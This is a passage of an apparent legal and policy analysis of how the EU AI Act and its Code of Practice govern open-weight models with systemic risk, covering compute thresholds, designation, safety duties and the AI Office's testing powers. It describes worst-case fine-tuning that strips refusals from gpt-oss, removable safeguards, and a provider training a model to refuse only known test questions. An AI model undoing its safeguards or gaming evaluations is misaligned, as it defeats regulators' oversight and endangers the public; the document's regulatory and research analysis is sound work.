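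The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, and this gap could matter more for dual-use risks. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open Source AI* (2024) notes that academics could publish such a model under an open licence, and a company could then use it commercially without the model ever having met the Act's safety rules. For general-purpose models, the research exclusion ends once they are placed on the market. But a university that gives its weights away outside any commercial activity may never place them on the market, in which case even the duties of the upper tier would not apply to it.

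## How an open model comes to be classified as a systemic risk

The safety duties apply only once a model is classified as a systemic risk, so the classification rules determine which open models a provider must check for weapons and cyber risks.

### Two ways into the upper tier

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model is classified as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as indicators and benchmarks. Most benchmarks need a working model, so the Act also sets a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk by decision, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

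Under the first route, a model enters the tier as soon as it meets the condition, without any decision, and its provider must meet the full safety duties from that moment. Read literally, the condition covers a model that used less compute but still matches the most capable models, even if the Commission does not know it exists.

The European Commission reads the rule more narrowly. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it says it does not expect providers below the compute threshold to notify it or to follow the safety and security rules unless it has designated their model. A court could read Article 51 differently, but the Commission would find it hard to fine a provider for relying on the Commission's published answer. Designation is therefore the only practical route to systemic-risk classification for a capable open model trained with less compute than the threshold.

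### Estimating training compute

Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which consist of many parts and use only a few of them for any one token. The idle parameters make the file larger but add little computation.

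The formula puts two well-known open-weight models on opposite sides of the line:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | About a third of the threshold |

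The compute estimate for DeepSeek-V3 depends on which parameters the formula counts. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. The formula in the Guidelines uses the total number of parameters, but the European Commission offers it only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, the Commission's method is to multiply the number of passes made during training by the operations in each pass. Idle parameters perform almost no operations, so this method in effect counts only the active ones.

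A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Guidelines give the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, though outsiders can rarely check such figures.

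The AI Office can use the first formula to work out how much training text would take an open model over the threshold, because the model's architecture is public and the amount of text is often the only missing number. If Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters, it would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. That amount is realistic, since the Guidelines mention two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters whose developers trained them on 36 trillion tokens.

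If 2% of the 2.8 trillion parameters in Moonshot's Kimi K3 were active at a time, the model would reach the compute threshold after training on about 30 trillion tokens. If the share were 5.5%, as in DeepSeek-V3, 11 trillion would be enough. K3 is therefore more likely to be above the threshold than below it, but its total parameter count is not enough to confirm this.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used slightly more than the 10^25 threshold.

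### What counts towards the total

The simple formula covers only the training itself, but the legal threshold applies to cumulative compute. The European Commission generally wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, from the first large training run to later fine-tuning.

This includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Generating the data can take more computation than training on it. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a model of the same size on the best trillion. At two operations per parameter for each token, generation takes about 10^24 FLOP, over three times as much as training on the selected text.

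Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. They also need not count the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled open model can therefore gain much of the larger model's skill while adding little to its own compute total. The Guidelines also exclude safety tests and failed experiments, which is easier to justify because these do not make the finished model more capable.

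Later training by the same provider counts toward the original model's total training compute. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. Providers must therefore keep counting compute after release, and a model can pass the systemic-risk threshold months after its weights became public.

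The same rule can also delay compliance. The European Commission accepts that the transition period for models from before August 2025 may still cover a version released today if it comes from an older pre-training run. In late 2026, a company could publish new weights that are much better at hacking and still be within the transition period. The Commission chose this broad definition to give providers legal certainty, since it is hard to say how much further training makes a new model. It also notes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is new.

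### Notice before the weights are public

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The deadline can therefore fall long before training ends. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page explains that this is because training takes considerable planning and providers allocate the computing power in advance.

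Under the Guidelines, providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold. If it is under, they should keep monitoring their compute use and notify the Commission later if necessary.

Recital 112 describes early notice as especially important for models that providers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. Notification is meant to give the AI Office time to act between the start of training and publication.

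The notice contains little information. The European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. Neither shows whether the provider will publish the weights, so the Office would have to ask. If a provider expects its model to stay below the threshold, the Commission may not learn of the model until it becomes public.

### Contesting the presumption

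A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the number of training examples and the tools the model is likely to use. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

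Safeguards do not prevent a model from being classified as a systemic risk, because the European Commission regards a model with good protections as one that still poses systemic risks, which its provider has to keep reducing. This approach is well suited to open models, since people who have the weights can often remove the protections.

The provider of an open model may find it easiest to argue that the model has fallen behind the most advanced ones. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability, and a model published in 2024 will be far behind those of late 2026. Llama 3.1 405B, at nearly four times the threshold, is an obvious candidate. If the argument succeeded, the provider's safety duties would end even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

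The provider's duties continue while it contests the presumption. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider receives the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can still designate the model later.

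### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek-V3 shows how loose the link between compute and capability can be. According to DeepSeek, the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although on the estimates above it used less than a tenth of the compute. The presumption applied to Llama 3.1 405B but not to DeepSeek-V3. A developer can train a model with 37 billion active parameters on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek used, before the formula reaches 10^25.

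The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Compute is also useful for open models because a provider knows the figure before it has anything to publish. Tests of hacking or laboratory knowledge are better indicators of danger, but they come later, often after the weights are public.

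The Commission could lower the threshold by delegated act, but that would also bring in many models that pose no such danger. Designation lets it choose individual models instead.

### Designation and the evidence it needs

The Commission can designate a model on two grounds, which determine when the provider's duties begin. If a provider failed to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1). The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider was already in breach and may face a fine. The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(4) if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision.

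An efficient open model would normally fall under Article 52(4), so the provider could lawfully have published the weights without any safety assessment. Designation would still affect later versions from the same pre-training run, because the Commission counts them as the same model. The provider would have to assess and reduce the risks of an improved version before publishing it.

Decisions under Article 52(4) rest on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

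- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
- its reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
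- the number of registered end users

The reach criteria fit closed services better than open weights. A company that sells access to its model knows how many business customers it has, while people who download a model from a public site do not register with its developer. Companies that host copies have their own customers, whom the developer may not know about. The Commission could still use download counts or surveys to show that an open model is widespread, but it could not easily rely on the presumption.

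Evidence about capabilities is easier to collect, because the AI Office can count the parameters in the published files and run the model on its own computers without asking the provider for access. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation, so tests like AISI's simulated company network are directly relevant. The AI Office can also draw on six reports on compute thresholds and ways of categorising models (European Commission, 2025). The reports came from a pool of experts that the Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated between September 2024 and June 2025.

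The Commission would find it harder to prove that an open model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Moonshot could point to the joint AISI and CAISI tests, in which Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading US models. The Commission would have a better case on GLM-5.3 using Anthropic's study, in which the model nearly matched Mythos at building working attacks. Z.ai could answer that GLM-5.3 failed most of the simulated attacks in Irregular's tests.

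Articles 51 and 3(64) do not specify whether a model can be classified as a systemic risk if it matches the best models in one dangerous field but trails them in most others. Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences suggests that specialised abilities can count, but the Act compares models with "the most advanced", which a provider would read as a comparison of overall ability. The Court of Justice may have to decide this if the Commission designates a model on evidence from a single field.

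None of the annex's seven criteria refers to weapons, cyberattacks or the fact that a release cannot be undone. The Commission can consider dangerous capabilities under the criterion on evaluations, but the annex sets no weight for them. The Commission could amend the annex by delegated act.

A provider whose model has been designated under Article 52(4) must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Its request must include objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Better closed models will almost certainly have appeared by then, and an open developer could present that as a new reason.

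### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The first ground does not depend on the model's compute or how it compares with other models, so the panel could use it for a small open model that gave unusually good instructions for making a pathogen.

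The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start work on an alert at any time on their own initiative, but they need a simple majority of the whole panel, 31 of 60 votes, to issue it. They then send it to the AI Office through a secure interface. The Office can ask for more information to complete the alert. Once it has the complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, test the model or ask the provider for measures. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

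The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. According to ai-act-law.eu, it must also name the provider's point of contact. Finding that contact may take some effort if the provider is outside the EU and its model qualifies for the open-source exemption, because the provider then need not have a representative in Europe.

Open weights make the panel's other work easier. To obtain unpublished information about a model, the panel's rapporteur (the member leading the task) needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may then see the material. Members can download and test an open model's weights without these approvals or restrictions. They may have to do so unpaid, however, because the regulation provides payment for tasks that the AI Office requests,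 and an alert that members prepare on their own initiative does not seem to qualify.

Even a fast alert may not lead to designation before an open model is released. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks. If the panel had voted on the first day of that delay, the AI Office's deadline would have fallen on about the day of publication, and the Commission would still have had to decide separately whether to designate the model. An alert is more likely to be useful before the developer releases its next version.

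The panel can help without voting. The European Commission lists advice on classification among the panel's core responsibilities, so a few members could help the AI Office prepare a designation that the Commission then adopts on its own initiative.

### Whether the Commission has used these powers

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts during that first year. But the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so there was no panel to issue alerts for the first ten months.

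Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. In late October 2026, the Commission's page on Article 52 linked to the Guidelines but not to a list. The Commission could have published one elsewhere, so this is only weak evidence that none existed. Whether the Commission has designated any model or received any alert remains unconfirmed.

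The panel may have issued an alert even if none has been announced. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential information, but does not list alerts among the documents to be published. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts on an alert. The public might learn of an alert only if the Commission later designated the model.

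The list may also be incomplete, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. A provider whose model is not listed may still have safety duties, since those duties come from the classification. For a company choosing an open model to build on, the list would still be the easiest way to check whether the developer has to assess weapons and cyber risks.

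In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, to questions it had sent in late August about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the rules or that its model is in the upper tier.

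## What a provider must do about dangerous capabilities before releasing weights

Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider has four duties under Article 55(1), and an open licence removes none of them. According to the EU AI Act's *Article 55* page, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm
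- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack

The second duty matters most for open models because it includes risks from the model's use, which the provider cannot monitor once the weights are public. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. For companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supply much of this detail. Following them helps a provider show compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it.

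### Naming the risks and setting limits

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce risks. It must finish the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. Since the Commission wants companies to notify it about large models before the main training run starts, a company can finish the Framework while it can still change the training data.

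Every signatory must consider four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- **Cyber offence:** it enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws and building exploits automatically.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
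- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses it to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each one could lead to harm. Samwald and colleagues include the release strategy and the ease of removing guardrails among the sources of risk. A company that plans to publish weights must therefore also write scenarios for copies outside its own servers, where it cannot watch for abuse. Loss of control also differs for an open model, because the provider can no longer shut down other people's copies after release, though the people running them may still be able to.

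Next, the signatory sets risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and explains which of them it considers acceptable and why. For each of the four named risks, it must define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In biology, for example, a company might set a low tier for models that can explain published research and a high tier for models that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The Code does not set the tiers, so two companies can set different ones.

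The limits must include a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that missed something, and people circumventing or disabling the safeguards. A company can tighten access to a closed model if the margin turns out to be too small, but the margin for an open model has to be right at release and must allow for tools that nobody has built yet.

### Testing the model as an attacker would use it

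A model can look harmless in a test because it refuses to answer or because the testers gave it poor tools. Signatories must therefore try to bring out its full abilities, using at least the skill and resources of the attackers in their scenarios. One suggested method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected material. Signatories must also assess the most advanced versions of the model with few or no safeguards.

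Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, about half that time, although it may have started testing earlier.

OpenAI ran this kind of worst-case test before it published gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who had a seven-figure computing budget but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models until it almost never refused, then made one version as capable as they could make it in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI released neither version.

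OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company tested whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under its own safety rules, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, where it led by one point. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The hacking version did no better than o3 on any test, and in the simulated networks every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.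 On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score.

The tests may still have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly little specialist training data, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also did not retrain the rival open models for maximum danger, so the comparison probably understates what those rivals could do and overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to want outside testing beyond SecureBio's.

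The cyber findings cannot be applied to newer models. About a year later, Kimi K3 carried out a complete attack on a simulated company network. Other providers can reuse the method, but they would have to apply it afresh to each model.

### Outside evaluators and models already judged safe

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. One of the two exceptions is for a signatory that can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. That signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

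The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment under the Code. In both cases, the signatory must have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, on relevant quick benchmarks, and the signatory must not know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

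Open weights make it easier to use another company's model as the reference. The signatory needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights, and rivals rarely share that information for closed models. An open model's weights may still not be enough, because its developer may keep the training data and test results private.

The chapter does not directly rule out a company using its own closed model as the reference for an equally capable open one. But it treats the release strategy as a source of risk, so the company would struggle to argue that publishing the weights makes no material difference.

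Signatories may disregard minor gains in capability over the reference model if those gains do not materially increase the risk. This saves work on near-identical models, but a company could rely on it for one small gain after another, and the gains could add up, as they can across successive open releases. To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging the absolute risk of an open release as well as the risk it adds beyond that of existing models.

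### Precautions that survive release

The safeguards must withstand attacks, and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. Signatories must also choose safeguards that suit how they will release the model. Several of the Code's examples, such as monitoring what people ask and filtering the answers, work only while the provider controls access. Refusal training does not depend on that control, but it is often easy to undo.

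A more durable approach may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material on dual-use biology. They compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

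The filtered models knew much less about the sensitive topics and did as well as the unfiltered one in unrelated subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers had also removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.

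They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless retraining can also undo safeguards, which matters because businesses routinely adapt open models to their own data. Further training on Wikipedia text did not bring back the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

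These results have several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers combined different attacks.
- The questions tested factual knowledge related to biological threats, and a person needs much more than that to make a weapon.
- The longest retraining attack took about 17 hours on two processors. An attacker with the budget that OpenAI assumed could go much further.
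- Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and larger models may work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. When it trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text from several biology datasets and filtered out some hazardous material. But gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. The two findings are compatible, because half of a large dataset may still be enough for a model to learn the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether.

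Filtering is probably less useful against cyberattacks. A model learns to find flaws in software largely from the same code and manuals that teach it to program, so a developer could not remove that knowledge without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Filtering also has drawbacks in biology, since vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as people who want to make a pathogen.

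A provider has to decide whether to filter its training data before the main training run. If it discovers the danger in the final tests, it can retrain the model at great expense, keep the weights private or publish them with weaker protection. The Code suggests staged access, which gives the provider some time. It could first offer the model on its own servers to approved users, then publish the weights if monitoring shows no serious problem. But a few months of monitored use would not show what people might do with unmonitored copies.

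### The decision and the report

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce them to an acceptable level. This may require it to withhold the model, restrict it through the licence or other conditions, withdraw it or recall it. The signatory must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For open weights, withholding the model is the most reliable of these steps.

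The company makes this decision itself. It reports its reasons to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must explain:

- why the risks are acceptable, and what could change that conclusion
- how the model performed in each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs
- how the risks with safeguards compare with those of the model at its full capability
- which safeguards the company used and what their limits are
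- what outside evaluators found, if they took part

The company must send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. Samwald and colleagues allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must then send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape, but the full test results can follow. A three-week delay may do little harm with a closed model, but with open weights, thousands of people could already have the model when the AI Office first sees a worrying result. The Code could avoid this by requiring the full report some weeks before any release of weights.

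### Which duties lose their object after release

The duty to protect the weights from theft changes most. Before release, signatories must guard against insiders and outside groups, including a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This matters even if the developer plans to publish the model, because a thief could release it before testing is finished. Under the Code, the duty ends once a model's weights are available for download. Article 55(1)(d) doesn't say that the duty ends then, but after publication little is left to protect except unreleased versions and the integrity of the official files.

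The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing it. So as open models improve, signatories have to guard fewer of their closed ones. The exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. If a signatory compared only general ability, it could leave a model unprotected even if that model had more knowledge of pathogens than any open model.

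A provider continues monitoring after release, but has less information. It can still search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of misuse, collect reports from users and support outside research. One suggested method, monitoring hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model produces before its answer), expressly applies to models whose weights are not public.

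Signatories must normally give independent researchers free access to their most capable released version, which they can do by publishing the weights. They must also provide access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If a company has a version trained never to refuse, publishing only the safety-trained weights would not meet this second requirement, but the company can give researchers the other version privately, under security conditions.

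The duty to report serious incidents remains in full, but it depends on the provider finding out about them. Signatories have these deadlines for an initial report:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

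The time limit for reporting runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If criminals use a private copy to attack a hospital, the company may learn of it from the police months later, or never. Its report should also include the inputs that led to the harm, but those are on the criminals' computers. Samwald and colleagues ask only for information to the best of the signatory's knowledge.

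A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to think the risks may no longer be acceptable, for example because new tools have made the model more capable. The AI Office then learns that the original judgement was wrong, and defenders can prepare if the signatory warns them. The update comes too late to affect existing copies of the model, but it can influence the next version.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

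The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The Commission lists xAI separately and says the company must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

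Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026. The Commission's list of signatories includes no Chinese developer of the open models in the cyber tests described earlier. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are all missing. The list may be slightly out of date, because the Commission adds names as it confirms the signatures.

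The companies behind the most capable open models in those tests are not bound by the Code's provisions on testing for attackers or holding back a risky release. The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. That may be true of advanced models as a whole, but it is misleading for open-weight models.

Providers that don't sign the Code of Practice still have the duties of Article 55 if their models are classed as having systemic risk. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. The Commission expects them to report their measures and explain how these meet the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. They may also get more requests for information and model access than signatories do. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their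 commitments under the Code. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then have to show compliance in the same way as non-signatories.

The Code will probably influence even companies that refuse to sign it. Moonshot, for example, could use a different test for hacking skill or a different kind of safeguard. But if it released a dangerous model without testing how fine-tuning could change it, it would have to explain why its approach was adequate when the Code requires more.

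### Whether Article 55 can forbid an open release

Article 55 does not mention open weights or require the Commission's approval before release, so a provider has a strong argument that it may publish them. The duty is to assess and mitigate risks, not eliminate them. The legislators wrote rules for open models with systemic risk and did not prohibit them. The Code also provides for signatories publishing weights, since it ends the security duty at that point and accepts publication as a way to give researchers access.

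The provider could also argue that releasing its model adds little marginal risk if a similar model is already available. The Code's exemption from the security duty uses this kind of reasoning, but there is no equivalent exemption from Measure 4.2. A signatory that had found its model's risks unacceptable therefore could not publish it merely because a competitor had released something similar. It could, however, use the competitor's model as evidence when assessing how much harm its own would cause.

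Article 55(1)(b) could also be read to prohibit some releases of weights, because it requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that the only effective safeguards are filters on the provider's servers. Publishing the weights would let people run the model without those filters, even though the provider's own risk assessment depends on them. The Commission could then argue that the provider has not mitigated the risk at all and has therefore breached the article. Under this reading, the provider could still offer the model as a monitored service.

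For signatories, the Code supports this second reading. They may release a model only if its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and their safeguards must be robust against fine-tuning. A recital also commits them to the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking. A signatory whose own tests placed an open model in an unacceptable tier would break its commitment by publishing it. But each signatory sets its own tiers, and if they were lenient, the Commission would first have to show that they were not appropriate.

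The second reading seems better for an extreme case like the pathogen example, because a duty to mitigate would mean little if a provider could discard its only working safeguard. That reading would be much harder to apply to a model such as Kimi K3, which trails the best closed models and whose skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. The provider could reasonably claim that the benefits are large and the added risk is modest, and neither Article 55 nor the Code provides a way to weigh the two. A general ban on publishing the weights of systemic-risk models would go beyond the text and need an amendment.

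The Commission has separate powers to order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but even in the extreme case it would need to know about the danger before the weights were public. The Model Report may reach it only on the day of release. The AI Office can use the earlier compute notice and the Framework to identify which models to ask about, but it would have to ask before the provider had finished its own assessment.

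## How the AI Office obtains information and tests models

Providers describe their own models in the notices and reports they send to the AI Office. To check those descriptions, the Commission can demand documents and answers under Article 91 of the AI Act, and the AI Office can test models under Article 92. Open weights make testing much easier, because the Office can download them without requesting access.

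### Requests for information

Article 91 (European Commission, *Article 91*) allows the Commission to ask the provider of any general-purpose model for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must then supply the information. Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

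A provider covered by the open-source exemption may have no technical documentation to hand over, but the Commission can still ask about training compute to check whether the provider should have notified it. Asking what information about pathogens the model can produce is harder to justify, because the provider has no duty to test for that.

The Commission can also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel, under the conditions described earlier.

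Articles 91 and 92 allow, but do not require, the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting information or access to a model. Before requesting access, the Office may use the dialogue to learn about the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other precautions. Neither article sets a time limit for the dialogue, so if a provider is about to publish its model's weights, the talks could continue until after the release.

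### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model under Article 92, but it does not need the Board's consent. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, an evaluation can have two purposes:

- to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate the EU-level systemic risks of a model in the upper tier, in particular after a qualified alert

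The Office can therefore test a systemic-risk model without waiting for an alert or sending questions first. For an open-source model below the systemic-risk tier, it must request information first and can then check only the few duties the provider still has. A test of whether the model can help make a nerve agent would not show whether the provider has published its training summary.

The Office could argue that the test shows whether the model already has high-impact capabilities, and that if it does, the provider should have notified the Commission. But this argument is weak while the Commission does not expect providers to notify it of models below the compute threshold.

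To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access to it through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline, and it may fine a provider that refuses.

### What access can include

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how such evaluations work. Under Article 2, the Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It may also ask to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and to have every level of access that the provider's employees have.

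The access a provider gives must suit the aims of the evaluation. The Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline in a decision, and it can set minimum speeds. Without a minimum, a provider could comply by offering a connection too slow for the thousands of attempts a thorough cyber test may need. The provider must also remove any technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. If the aim is to measure a model's full ability in biology, a filter that blocks biology questions would seem to be such a constraint.

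The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A provider that saw the test questions could train its model's next version to refuse those exact questions without making it refuse similar ones. But if the provider hosts the model, the Commission may find it hard to verify that the logging is off.

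### How the Commission chooses outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Under Article 4 of the same regulation, it normally invites applications. It can keep a standing list of suitable candidates and choose from it without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procedure under the EU's general financial rules.

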